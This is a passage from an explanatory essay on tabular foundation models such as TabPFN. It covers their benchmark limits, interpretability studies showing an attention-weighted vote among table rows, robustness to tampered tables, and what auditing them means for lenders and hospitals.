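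The TabPFN-3.5 report is most useful for the weaknesses it describes. On a second benchmark, tuned conventional networks still did best on very large tables and on test cases from a later period or from a group missing from the table, such as a new hospital. For new groups and later periods, the company reports a tie on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Zech's pneumonia detectors failed on this kind of change, and a benchmark that splits each table at random would not have revealed the weakness on new groups and later periods.

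Independent results are fewer but mostly favourable. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, a strong form of boosted trees, on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 on values that other networks had extracted from pictures, text and sound. Over 22,820 tests, it gave the most reliable probabilities of nine methods on average. Probabilities are reliable if, for example, cases rated 70 per cent likely turn out that way about 70 per cent of the time. TabPFN-2.5 was more accurate than the other methods mainly when there were at least 50 labelled examples per class and no more than 32 columns.

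Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared the older TabPFNv2 with a tuned XGBoost on 49 classification tables. On average, TabPFNv2 classified 85.4 per cent of test rows correctly and XGBoost 82.8 per cent. Part of that lead may come from the group's data preparation, which gave both models categories such as job type as plain numbers. When the group let XGBoost treat categories as categories on the 16 tables that had them, the two models were nearly equal, at 77.4 and 77.3 per cent.

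### A vote among the rows

Biloš and colleagues studied how TabPFNv2 turns a table into a prediction. The network has twelve blocks, and in each one the new row draws on the rows of the table in varying proportions. They found that in the tenth block these proportions become sharply concentrated on a few rows. Using only those proportions to take a weighted vote of the rows' labels gives a result that correlates with the network's own probabilities at 0.89. The correlation is highest with two classes (0.93) and lower with ten (0.80).

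Forcing the tenth block to attend to all rows equally tested whether the correlation was only a by-product. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what one gets by always guessing the most common class. This shows that the network depends on those proportions, though later blocks may still contribute when there are many classes.

TabICLv2 does about as well as TabPFNv2, but a rule other than the vote describes it. This rule averages the network's internal values for the training rows of each class and assigns the new row to the class with the nearest average. Biloš and colleagues tried both rules on both networks.

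| Network | Accuracy of the network itself | Accuracy of the weighted vote | Accuracy of the nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |

The three networks differ by one point in accuracy, so a leaderboard would not distinguish them. The group's rules are simple approximations that give nearly the same answers as the networks, though the vote loses five points even on TabPFNv2. The group does not claim that the rules describe the computation itself.

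Prior Labs designed the last stage of TabPFN-3 as a weighted vote. Each training row gets a weight, and the probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label, averaged over several sets of weights. If three past borrowers get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the new applicant's risk of default is 0.7. A lender could therefore list the borrowers who counted most towards a refusal. The sum is exact, but like Steerling-8B's sum over concepts, it covers only the last stage of the computation. Before that, a network with 53 million parameters determines which borrowers resemble the applicant, and its representation of each borrower depends on the rest of the table.

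### What the layers hold

Other groups have used probes, which show what information a layer contains but not whether the network uses it. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave TabPFN v2 synthetic tables where the answer was a × b + c. A linear probe could read the product a × b from the middle layers but less well from later ones, as if the network multiplied first and then added. In simple problems, a probe could read the final answer at layer 5, several layers before the network's own output stage could use it.

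In their most telling experiment, they made many tables, each with its own pair of coefficients for two columns, and trained one probe to read the coefficients from the network's internal values. The probe did badly even on the tables it was trained on. When they merged the tables into one, with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied, a probe succeeded. They conclude that the network does not represent a coefficient in the same way from one table to the next, and they suspect that the successful probe was partly recognising which coefficient pair applied. A quantity located for one table may therefore sit elsewhere for the next, whereas the five frequencies found in the addition network could be relied on for every input. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports similar evidence from TabPFN-2.5. Removing one attention head did the most damage on both of two invented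 data sets, but the head's effect peaked at a different layer in each.

Much of the network may do little that needs depth. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half the blocks in each of eight such networks with a single linear map, and the median AUC over 171 data sets fell by at most 0.002. Deleting blocks without replacing them made performance collapse in most of the networks, so the blocks did affect the output, but one matrix could approximate their effect. When they kept only one block, six of the networks had their largest drop on monks-2, a table whose labels follow a logical rule.

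### Tampering with the table

If a network votes among rows, someone who knows this should be able to alter a table in ways that make the vote less accurate. Biloš and colleagues altered the tables in several ways and compared TabPFNv2's average accuracy over the 49 data sets with that of XGBoost models fitted to the same altered tables.

| Change to the table | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost | 95% interval for the difference |
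|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.828 | +0.010 to +0.047 |
| Noisy rows added | 0.845 | 0.821 | +0.009 to +0.045 |
| Labels flipped on the most central rows | 0.828 | 0.782 | +0.030 to +0.066 |
| Strongest patterns across columns weakened, others amplified | 0.796 | 0.758 | +0.024 to +0.055 |
| Values replaced by their rank in the column | 0.756 | 0.737 | −0.014 to +0.051 |

TabPFNv2 stayed ahead on average in every row, although its lead in the last row could be due to chance. The researchers think the third and fifth rows confirm their account, because flipping the labels of central rows should corrupt a vote, and replacing values with ranks should destroy the distances that a similarity depends on. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because XGBoost takes no vote, yet flipping the labels hurt it more. Their case therefore depends on an ordinary small network, which lost 2.8 points,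 compared with TabPFNv2's 3.9, on a smaller set of tables and with widely overlapping margins of error.

The rank test also seems to have put the training and test rows on different scales, perhaps because the researchers ranked them separately, and that would lower any classifier's score. XGBoost's decision trees use only the order of the values in a column, so a change that preserves this order across training and test rows should barely affect them. Another order-preserving change didn't lower XGBoost's score, but ranking lowered it by 7.6 points on the smaller set. The experiment with equal attention is much better evidence for the vote.

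### Scrutiny when every table makes a new classifier

With a fixed training table, TabPFN is an ordinary function of the new case, so any test that only requires querying the model still works. A lender can hold back some rows and score the predictions on them, split the results by a suspected cue, or change one fact about a refused applicant and see whether the prediction changes. The lender can also compute Shapley values, which have the same limits here as for any model. Prior Labs reports computing them up to 120 times faster by keeping the processed table in memory.

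These test results apply only to that table. When the lender adds last month's loans, or even a single row, the function changes without any training, so no refit occurs that could trigger a new audit, as it could with boosted trees. An auditor therefore has to treat the table as part of the classifier and keep a dated copy of it, because the weights alone don't show how this lender scores people.

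Given the pneumonia records, TabPFN would very probably rate asthmatic patients as safer, as the earlier models did. A doctor who noticed this would have to change the table, because TabPFN has no curve to redraw. Each repair could be tried in seconds, without a training run, but anyone who can edit the table can also change the classifier.

Training on causal models doesn't protect the patients either, because the network still learns to predict outcomes under the usual care. Prior Labs lists separate networks, such as Do-PFN and CausalPFN, trained to predict the effect of changing treatment.

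People can also test a classifier for properties that any sensible classifier should have, without knowing its rule. The order of a table's columns means nothing, so shuffling them should not change any predictions. Biloš and colleagues found that shuffling changed 1.8 per cent of TabPFNv2's predictions on average. On one table, about defects in printing cylinders, accuracy differed by 8 percentage points between the best and worst orders. Renaming the classes changed 3.3 per cent of predictions. Setting one group of weights to zero removed part of the sensitivity to column order without reducing accuracy.

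That repair, unlike a repair to a table, reaches every user, because all users share the same weights. Knowledge of the internals carries over in the same way. If researchers establish that a version of TabPFN predicts by taking a vote among the table's rows, they have learned something about its predictions for hospitals and banks alike. But they would know only the learning method, and would still have to find out what it does with a given table.

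So far this work lags well behind the models in use. Biloš and colleagues studied a network with 7 million weights and left out TabPFN-2.5 and its successor because the licences did not suit their analysis. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million weights, and its most accurate mode is available only through Prior Labs' paid service. For users who need a fixed model, the company offers to convert TabPFN-2.5's behaviour on one table into a tree ensemble or a small conventional network. It suggests these for settings where regulation or the need for interpretability rules out a new kind of model. The converted models give an auditor one stable function to test, but a person still cannot read an ensemble of trees.
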